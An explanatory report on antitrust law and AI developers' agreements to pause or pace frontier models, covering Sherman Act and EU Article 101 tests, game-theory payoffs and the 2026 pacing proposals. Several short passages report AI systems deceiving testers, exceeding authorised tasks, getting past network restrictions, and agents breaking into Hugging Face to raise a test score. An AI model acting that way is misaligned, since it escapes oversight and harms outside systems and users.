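# Agreements among AI developers on release timing and access to frontier models

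## What developers could agree on, and what competition law asks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies train such models, including Anthropic (which sells the assistant Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). These developers compete for the same subscribers and business customers. They could agree on how fast to build more capable models, when to release them, or who may use them and on what terms. The usual reason for such an agreement is safety. A capable model can help attackers break into computer systems, or it can act in ways its makers did not intend, and testing for these risks takes time. But agreements between rivals fall under competition law (called antitrust law in the United States). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a joint slowdown in September 2026, and subscribers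 sued four developers within a week.

### Pace, release date and access terms

Take two invented developers, Alder and Birch. Each has a new model almost ready for sale and a successor in planning. An agreement on the pace of development might contain this clause:

> Until 1 January 2029, neither company will start a training run above the computing limit in Schedule A, or let AI systems direct more than a quarter of the work on its next model.

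The law firm Holland & Knight finds the same ingredients in Amodei's proposal: the computing power that goes into training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. An agreement on the release date is simpler:

> Neither company will make its new model available to anyone outside the company before 1 June 2027.

Access terms govern what happens once the model is out:

> For six months after release, each company will offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, with the safeguards in Schedule B, and for at least $200 a month.

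Anyone can see whether Alder has broken the release clause. The pace clause is much harder to police, because Birch would need to know something about what runs in Alder's data centres. The access clause includes an identity check, which is a safeguard, but its $200 price floor is plain price fixing, whatever the money pays for. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives a similar example, in which two developers agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price. It also describes an agreement in which one developer sells only to businesses and its rival only to consumers. That would be market allocation, which the courts treat as harshly as price fixing.

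### Why developers might want an agreement, and why buyers might not

Suppose that six more months of testing would spare two developers, Alder and Birch, some costly accidents. If both release their models now, each earns 30 units after the cost of accidents. If both wait, each earns 45. If only Birch waits, Alder takes most of the customers and earns 60, while Birch earns 15. Alder therefore earns more by releasing now, whether Birch waits (60 against 45) or releases (30 against 15). Birch faces the same payoffs, so both release and earn 30 each, although both would earn 45 if they waited.

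In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all developers to stop large training runs for six months (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

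The sums leave out the customers, who get the better model in June instead of December. They may also pay more for the old one in the meantime, because neither company has to respond to a rival's launch. In their complaint, quoted in The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers object to a deal that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". Some customers would gain from a model with fewer faults, but much of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to people who aren't customers, and competition law is poorly suited to counting that benefit.

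Courts have another reason to be suspicious, because two shops that both want to charge more face the same incentives as Alder and Birch. Each would gain if both raised prices, but would lose by raising them alone. A court therefore cannot tell whether an agreement is good just from the fact that companies need it to escape competitive pressure.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* (1890), which declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover many ordinary contracts. In *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018), a dispute over the terms a credit-card company set for shops, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that Section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025)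 lists the usual issues in a Section 1 case: whether an agreement exists, which legal test applies, and whether the restraint is unreasonable under that test.

A violation of Section 1 first requires an agreement. Suppose Alder decides alone to hold its model back until June, and Birch reads the announcement, concludes that it is under less pressure to release, and holds back too. This is parallel conduct, and it does not violate Section 1 even if each company is watching the other closely. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) on this point. But an agreement need not be written down. Felstead quotes the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which refers to an "understanding or meeting of the minds". The manual treats the agreement itself as the offence, so prosecutors need not show that anyone carried it out.

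It is harder to judge whether rivals break competition law when they hire the same outside firm. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), guests sued over Las Vegas hotels' use of the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, upheld the dismissal of the suit. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing*, the hotels had not pooled confidential data and were free to ignore the software's recommendations. The court added that hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's prices. By analogy, developers that each hire the same safety evaluator have not made an agreement with each other if each remains free to decide what to do with the findings.

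A court then looks at the relationship between the parties. An agreement between competitors is horizontal, while one between a supplier and a customer, such as a company that rents out computing power and a developer that uses it, is vertical. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the credit-card case, typically only horizontal restraints can be unlawful without proof of their effects.

That harsher treatment is the per se rule. It covers the kinds of agreement that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", such as price fixing, market allocation and output restrictions. In an output restriction, competitors agree to supply less, or later, than each would alone. Once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the court does not consider the defendants' reasons for it. Feng (2022), in a Harvard law journal, explains that courts use this rule because examining restraints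 one at a time is costly.

All other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) treats as the presumptive test. It has three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. The plaintiffs in the credit-card case failed here: they proved that shops paid higher fees, but the number of card transactions had grown. Customers of Alder and Birch could at least point to a clause that withholds a product for six months. They would still have to define the market, and if five other companies sell comparable models, a delay by two of them may do little harm.
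2. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition. A better-tested product might count. Safety as such is doubtful, since the Supreme Court in 1978 refused to hear from an association of engineers that price competition endangered the public.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that substantially less restrictive rules would bring the same benefit. The law firm Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA’s Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling* stresses that defendants no longer have to prove, as some courts had required, that they chose the least restrictive means available.

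The "quick look" lies between these two tests. A court uses it when anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics could see that the arrangement would hurt customers. The plaintiff then doesn't have to prove harm in the first step, and the defendants must justify the arrangement at once. In *Alston*, the justices wrote that a quick look can also show that an arrangement does no harm. *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022), a law review article, criticizes this for giving defendants a new way to avoid even a trial. This kind of quick approval would be little use to the leading AI developers acting together. The college sports association in *Alston* asked for lenient review as a joint venture, and the Court refused because the association held monopoly power in its market.

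### Which test would a joint slowdown face?

Felstead observes that rivals who pause together have, on the face of it, agreed to keep products off the market, and that a court that saw this as an output restriction would condemn it without considering their reasons. Holland & Knight agree that even a compelling safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as "naked", meaning that its sole purpose is restriction.

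The Supreme Court does not always apply the per se rule to agreements that restrict output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football, it declined to do so because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. AI companies will struggle to use that argument, since they regularly release models without any agreement. The Court has also declined to apply the rule where judges lack experience with a type of arrangement, and that reasoning fits a safety slowdown better.

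The most promising legal basis for an agreement is the doctrine of ancillary restraints. If companies do useful work together, a court may apply the rule of reason to a restriction that the work reasonably requires. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, relies on this doctrine in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* and argues that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output. In the same article, John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers' own statements have made their position harder to defend. He says antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output and only then at its motives. He would have had the companies draw up safety protocols together, with later releases only as a consequence. Bergmayer's approach is easier to defend, but only if the companies really do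 the joint work and delay releases no longer than it requires.

### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases. A criminal conviction under Section 1 carries a fine of up to $100 million for a company, and a fine of up to $1 million or up to ten years in prison for an individual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, can bring only civil cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' laws.

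Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust suits, and they can recover treble damages, or three times their loss. If a court found that the six-month delay cost each of ten million subscribers $2 a month in value, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Private plaintiffs and the states can sue even when the federal agencies choose not to, so informal assurance from those agencies leaves much of the risk in place.

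The agencies' position is also unsettled. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and on 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into the subject. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and urged the agencies to judge collaborations by their likely effects, including restricted output and suppressed innovation, rather than their form. The law firm Wiley reports in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* that state attorneys general want the rule of reason to apply to collaborations that serve a procompetitive purpose, but oppose exceptions for particular industries.

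### Article 101 in the European Union

Developers that sell in Europe face a second rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids agreements between companies that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect" and may affect trade between member states. It also covers "concerted practices", a looser category in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The treaty's examples include agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment, and the pace clause between Alder and Birch would limit or control all three.

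If an agreement restricts competition by its object, the authorities need not prove its effects. This resembles the per se rule, except that the companies can in principle still invoke the exception in the article's third paragraph. To do so, they must prove that the agreement meets all four of the exception's conditions.

The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Alder and Birch could point to better-tested models. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, which is harder to show when the product arrives late, since an EU regulation on joint research lists "a quicker launch" among the things consumers gain from cooperation. The restrictions must be indispensable, so the companies would have to explain why each could not test its own model for as long as it liked. Their best answer is that each would lose too much by waiting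 alone, as calculated above. The agreement must also not let them eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Two developers among many could meet this condition, but all the leading developers together would find it very hard, and a slowdown that leaves one of them out may achieve little.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking EU competition law, and customers harmed by the breach can claim compensation in national courts.

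### From waiting alone to a common date

A company that delays its own model is safe under both systems, provided it decides independently. Even the subscribers who are suing accept that each developer may slow down for safety. A public offer to wait if others do is doubtful, because a rival's acceptance may create an agreement.

Sharing technical safety findings is usually lawful too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq compares such exchanges to the sharing of technical information about cyber threats, which federal agencies said in a 2014 policy statement was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. The antitrust risk depends on what information is shared. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a pending case in which turkey producers allegedly exchanged confidential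 data through a third party and used it to cut supply. A developer that lets a rival examine an unreleased model may unintentionally reveal roughly when the model will go on sale.

A common test carries somewhat more risk. If Alder and Birch adopt the same test for a model's ability to break into computer networks, and each decides for itself what to do about the result, the agreement does not limit output and the rule of reason very probably applies. The risk is greater if a bad result requires both companies to stop, or if the test is so expensive that a smaller rival cannot pass it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make their claims checkable, supported joint activities under proper antitrust procedures and warned against using them as cover for practices that harm consumers.

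A common release date is the hardest agreement to defend because competitors would be agreeing to delay supply, which in the United States risks condemnation under the per se rule. It also serves its purpose poorly, since the clause above would make a model that passes every test in April wait until June and would allow an unsafe model to go on sale in June.

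## Pausing together after a failed safety test

A joint pause is easier to justify after something has gone wrong. The open letter of 2023 asked developers to pause for six months regardless of what their models could do. *Coordinated Pausing*, published later that year by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, instead proposed that developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and resume once they have dealt with the problem.

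### From the failed test to the restart

Felstead, who examines the scheme under antitrust law, sets out its five steps. With Alder and Birch as the developers, they run like this:

1. Alder tests its model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks.
2. If the model fails, Alder stops training and fine-tuning it. Alder also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
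3. Birch learns of the failure and stops work on its own similar models.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Alder and Birch resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

This scheme avoids the main fault of a common release date, since a model that passes its tests can go on sale at once. But a narrow definition of a "similar" model would let Birch carry on with one that has the same dangerous ability, while a broad definition would let one failure stop most of the industry, including companies whose models may be harmless. The scheme also depends on honest testing, because Alder can avoid a pause by choosing an easy test or not reporting the result.

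It is harder to specify when developers should resume than when they should pause. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most deal only with a country that wants to leave early. Finke describes a trade-off that would also apply to an agreement between two companies. Resuming when the risk is low enough is the right condition, but people will disagree about whether the developers have met it. A fixed date is easy to check, but it has no connection with the risk, and developers can spend the pause preparing to race when it ends. Finke recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation set up at the start to work out the conditions for resuming. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about how long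 the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken.

### Four ways to make the others stop

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes Birch stop after Alder's model fails.

In the loosest version, Birch has promised nothing and faces only public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, because there is no agreement.

Alder and Birch could instead sign a contract. Each would hire an outside firm to test its models, tell the other about any failure, and pause if either developer's model fails. Felstead considers the legal risk substantial because a court could treat the contract as an output restriction.

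Alder and Birch avoid a contract with each other by signing separately with the same auditor. Each promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure by either company. The Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, by contrast, were free to ignore its recommendations. Felstead notes that the developers' commitments may work like a joint output restriction, because one company's failed test holds back the other's product. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least give them an argument for the rule of reason. A federal statute applies that rule to the standards work of standard-setting bodies, but Felstead leaves open whether the auditor could count as one.

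The last version is a legal duty to pause. Developers that stop because the law requires it do not violate antitrust law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical amount of computing power. Unlike the trigger in the 2023 scheme, a computing limit can apply before anyone trains the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a reason to stop before training, which is that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. But a computing limit goes out of date. The same proposal estimates that better algorithms cut the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must watch by a factor of three each year. For example, if inspectors had to watch clusters of 90,000 chips this year, they would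 have to watch clusters of 10,000 in two years.

### When waiting pays

Suppose that a test has failed and that Alder and Birch must each decide whether to wait or release. The table gives their earnings, Alder's first:

| | Birch waits | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the earlier example, each company earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. Here the gain is always 1, so public pressure changes Alder's decision only if a bad reputation would cost it more than 1.

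Suppose a contract adds a penalty of 2 for any detected breach. If the chance of detection is *p*, a breach lowers Alder's payoff by 2*p* on average. When Birch waits, Alder gets 4 − 2*p* by releasing, which is less than the 3 it gets by waiting only if *p* is above one half. When Birch releases, Alder gets 1 − 2*p* by releasing, which is less than the zero it gets by waiting under the same condition. Alder therefore does better by waiting only if detection is more likely than not. A penalty of 4 would lower the required chance to one quarter. A penalty below 1 would not deter a breach even if detection were certain.

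The scheme covers training and fine-tuning as well as release. Releases are public, but training and fine-tuning happen inside a company's own data centres, where a breach is harder to detect. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to the company's systems and staff, would make such a breach easier to find.

A court is unlikely to enforce a penalty in a contract that itself breaks antitrust law. The more realistic threat is that Birch will stop waiting too, which works only if Birch finds out in time. Suppose the two companies face the same choice every quarter, and each values next quarter's earnings at 80 per cent of this quarter's. Waiting indefinitely is then worth 15 to Alder. If Alder breaks the pause and Birch takes four quarters to notice, Alder earns 4 in each of those quarters and 1 in each quarter after that, which is worth 13.9. If Birch takes five quarters,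 the breach is worth 15.1, so Alder does better by cheating.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar effect in a fuller model. Two firms choose how fast to improve their technology while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, both race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high risk only restraint is. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, restraint is harder to sustain because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

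The table depends heavily on who suffers from an accident, as the result for high risk shows. If Alder's own release might ruin Alder, its earnings from releasing alone could fall from 4 to 2. Alder would then wait as long as Birch waited (3 against 2), even with no penalty for releasing, but it would still release if it expected Birch to do so (1 against 0). Alder would mainly need to know what Birch was doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that at high risk, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give way first.

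Monitoring costs money. In the table, each company earns 3 instead of 1 if the pause holds, so neither should spend more than 2 on monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar condition to a pause between two countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up, and the other must watch it more closely. In Gan's example, the follower could reach the leader's frozen position in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in under 6 months after two years. The agreement can hold for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot hold at all if monitoring costs twice as much. These figures are only illustrative because the inputs are assumed. The same mechanism would apply to companies, which also keep buying chips during a pause.

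### A third developer outside the agreement

Suppose a third developer, Cedar, has not signed the agreement. Once Cedar sells a model as good as the ones Alder and Birch are holding back, Alder and Birch gain less by waiting. If each now earns 1 when both wait, and either would earn 3 by releasing alone, a breach earns 2 more than waiting. That equals the penalty, so waiting would not be the better choice even if detection were certain.

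How long the pause stays effective depends on how far behind Cedar starts. The hardest case for Alder and Birch would be if Cedar published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall the copies or make users keep the safeguards. Several Chinese companies publish such models, so the gap between American and Chinese models roughly indicates the time available, although it doesn't directly measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Finke uses a gap of about seven months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

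If Cedar stays seven months behind, it will release its equivalent of Alder's model seven months after Alder could have released its own. A six-month pause would end a month before Cedar's release. During the last five months of a year-long pause, customers would be using Cedar's model, with whatever safeguards Cedar had chosen.

However, Cedar may slow down when the leaders stop, because some of its progress comes from learning what they have done. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch a leader that had halted. Gan adopts that figure for a follower that starts six months behind and has less computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. A large American developer that refused to join could therefore catch up with the paused leaders sooner than a smaller open-weight developer that started equally far behind.

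On these estimates, a pause that leaves out one capable rival stays effective for between four months and a year. That may be long enough to repair the software flaws a new model can find, but it is probably too short to solve a research problem such as making models reliably follow their developers' intentions.

### Promises that companies make alone

A developer can avoid the antitrust problem by promising to stop without asking its rivals for anything in return. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate how much such restraint would achieve. In its starting case, three developers each put half their computing power into building more capable AI, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one of them almost stops this research, the other two cut their share only to 35 per cent, and the chance falls to 57 per cent. A rule that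 bound all three would lower it to 6 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model leaves out what developers earn from customers in the meantime, so it may understate how willing they are to slow down, because they could use computing power freed from research to serve paying customers.

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two might then have an agreement that restricts output. The Charter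 leaves open which projects qualify. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but does not specify who would estimate that chance.

Most developers' safety policies are no firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the promises of 12 developers to halt development if their safeguards proved insufficient. Four scored 50 per cent, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less. For example, xAI, as the company was then called, said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta's promise to stop was clear, but it covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Such a condition weakens once a rival releases a model with the same ability, because later models no longer enable the threat uniquely.

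At the time of that review, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the table above. A developer with a long lead can wait without losing its customers, but in a close race, where a pledge to pause would matter most, a developer that waits risks earning nothing while its rival earns 4.

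By contrast, OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. It did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the problem: OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up on hard tasks, but a more persistent model might also take steps that nobody had approved.

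OpenAI had separately paused training and some other work with its most capable models a few days earlier. A different model had got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The pause resembled the second step of the 2023 scheme, in which a developer pauses its own work after a failure, but no agreement required OpenAI's rivals to pause too.

So a developer can hold back a model without a promise from anyone else. But OpenAI lost little by waiting. It still had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before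 releasing it, because its own customers would have little use for a tool that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it has done.

The case for an agreement is stronger when a model is useful to its users but dangerous to other people. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level in cybersecurity. Astra was also the company's first public model to reach the "high" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by increasing monitoring and tightening filters, and it put both models on sale. In its policy a year earlier, the company had promised to "halt further development" at critical thresholds. A company that makes such a promise alone also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to continue.

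*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers to state publicly who can stop a model and whether the stop would hold if competitors continued. OpenAI's decision held for seven weeks, which is little evidence of whether any developer would wait a year while its rivals took its customers. Many people who build these models doubt that one would. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement saying that every company faces pressure not to slow down on its own (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They asked the US government to support the development of coordination tools, which they believed did not yet exist. One signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design such mechanisms themselves before the government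 steps in.

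## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after an accident at OpenAI. A large group of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He told a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared for more capable models. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

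### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei turned this concern into a plan on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet.

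Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety research.

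The plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives embedded evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

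Only the second step requires competitors to act together. Its joint limit on progress would resemble the pace clause between Alder and Birch. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

The proposal sets no maximum rate of progress and no end date, so nobody can estimate what customers would lose. Because it also does not list the companies that would have to take part or set a penalty for breaking the limit, it gives a developer little more reason to trust its rivals than it had before.

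Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, supported Amodei the same day. He has distinguished between slowing research and withholding a capability from release. A developer that only withholds a finished model can still use it internally to build the next one, so recursive self-improvement continues. Withholding a model also keeps an existing product from customers, which makes their loss easier to prove. Slowing research would address Amodei's main concern but would be harder for outsiders to check.

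### Talks among three rivals

Altman also replied the same day. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, also supported the call.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had discussed a joint body before Amodei published his essay. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed that the talks had gone on for weeks. Business Today reports that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver from antitrust law. Lehane, however, thought the companies could work together on safety without one. His view is reasonable for a common testing standard but much less so for a joint limit on progress, where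 Amodei saw the legal difficulty. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and he told employees that the companies would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead.

The idea for the body came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In July he had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

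*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the companies' plan as of late September. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, but its enforcement powers were still unclear.

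They had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The lack of federal oversight weakens the comparison with FINRA, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules, while a purely private authority would have no such supervisor. The authority could also shut out a smaller developer that had no part in writing the tests if customers came to insist on its certificate.

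By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed two broader texts. On 9 November they joined a French-led declaration in which developers promised to report known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions for it. They also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, whose signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern safety procedures and, as reported, none limits how fast a developer may improve its models.

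### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei moved from coordination among companies to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before they sold it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
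2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
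5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency could block models above a capability threshold if their safeguards had not kept up.

A law would remove much of the antitrust problem, as would the legal duty to pause in the 2023 scheme, and it would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary pact. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter rules and does not want compliance to protect companies from claims for damages. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports both positions in his newsletter, thezvi, but doubts that the required risk reports would achieve much, since a determined company could write one that met the rules and revealed little.

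### How the speed limit would work

Developers already use AI for routine work on new models, such as writing code that filters training data. A future model might build its own successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and that no company should allow it. He proposes drawing the line between these uses with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, the developer could not use the new model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research would probably be exempt.

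Suppose Alder needs 120 days to develop its next model with its current tools, and its newest model would double the speed of this work. If Alder can use the newest model at once, it finishes in 60 days. If it must wait 60 days, it completes half the work at the old speed and the other half in 30 days, for a total of 90 days, so the wait delays the next model by 30 days.

If the newest model makes research ten times as fast, Alder would finish in 12 days without the rule and 66 days with it, so the same wait delays it by 54 days. The rule therefore has little effect while new models contribute little to research, and slows development more as they take over the work. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

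Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has begun. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic between August and October and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. But its estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

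In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A developer could try to avoid Amodei's rule by improving its models in small steps.

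The exemption for safety work would also be hard to apply. A new model that finds errors in a training program may make the next model both safer and more capable. Someone would have to decide which purpose counted, and a developer would have a strong reason to call the work safety research.

### Capability thresholds or a limit on computing power

Amodei considered two ways to implement the fifth principle. A law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second, with an agency setting the thresholds. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the agency could act before a model posed an imminent danger.

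Under a threshold, a developer with better safeguards could release a more capable model, so companies would still compete, partly on safety. A limit on computing power restricts careful and careless companies equally. But inspectors can count chips, while judging whether safeguards are adequate requires a science of risk assessment that is still immature. Partly for that reason, Lifland's group prefers to limit the computing power used for AI research, even though better algorithms would gradually make such limits less effective.

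Anthropic had earlier promoted a narrower draft bill in Congress, which the press published in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and the November essay goes further on both points, although it has no bill text or sponsor.

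### What the companies do without a law

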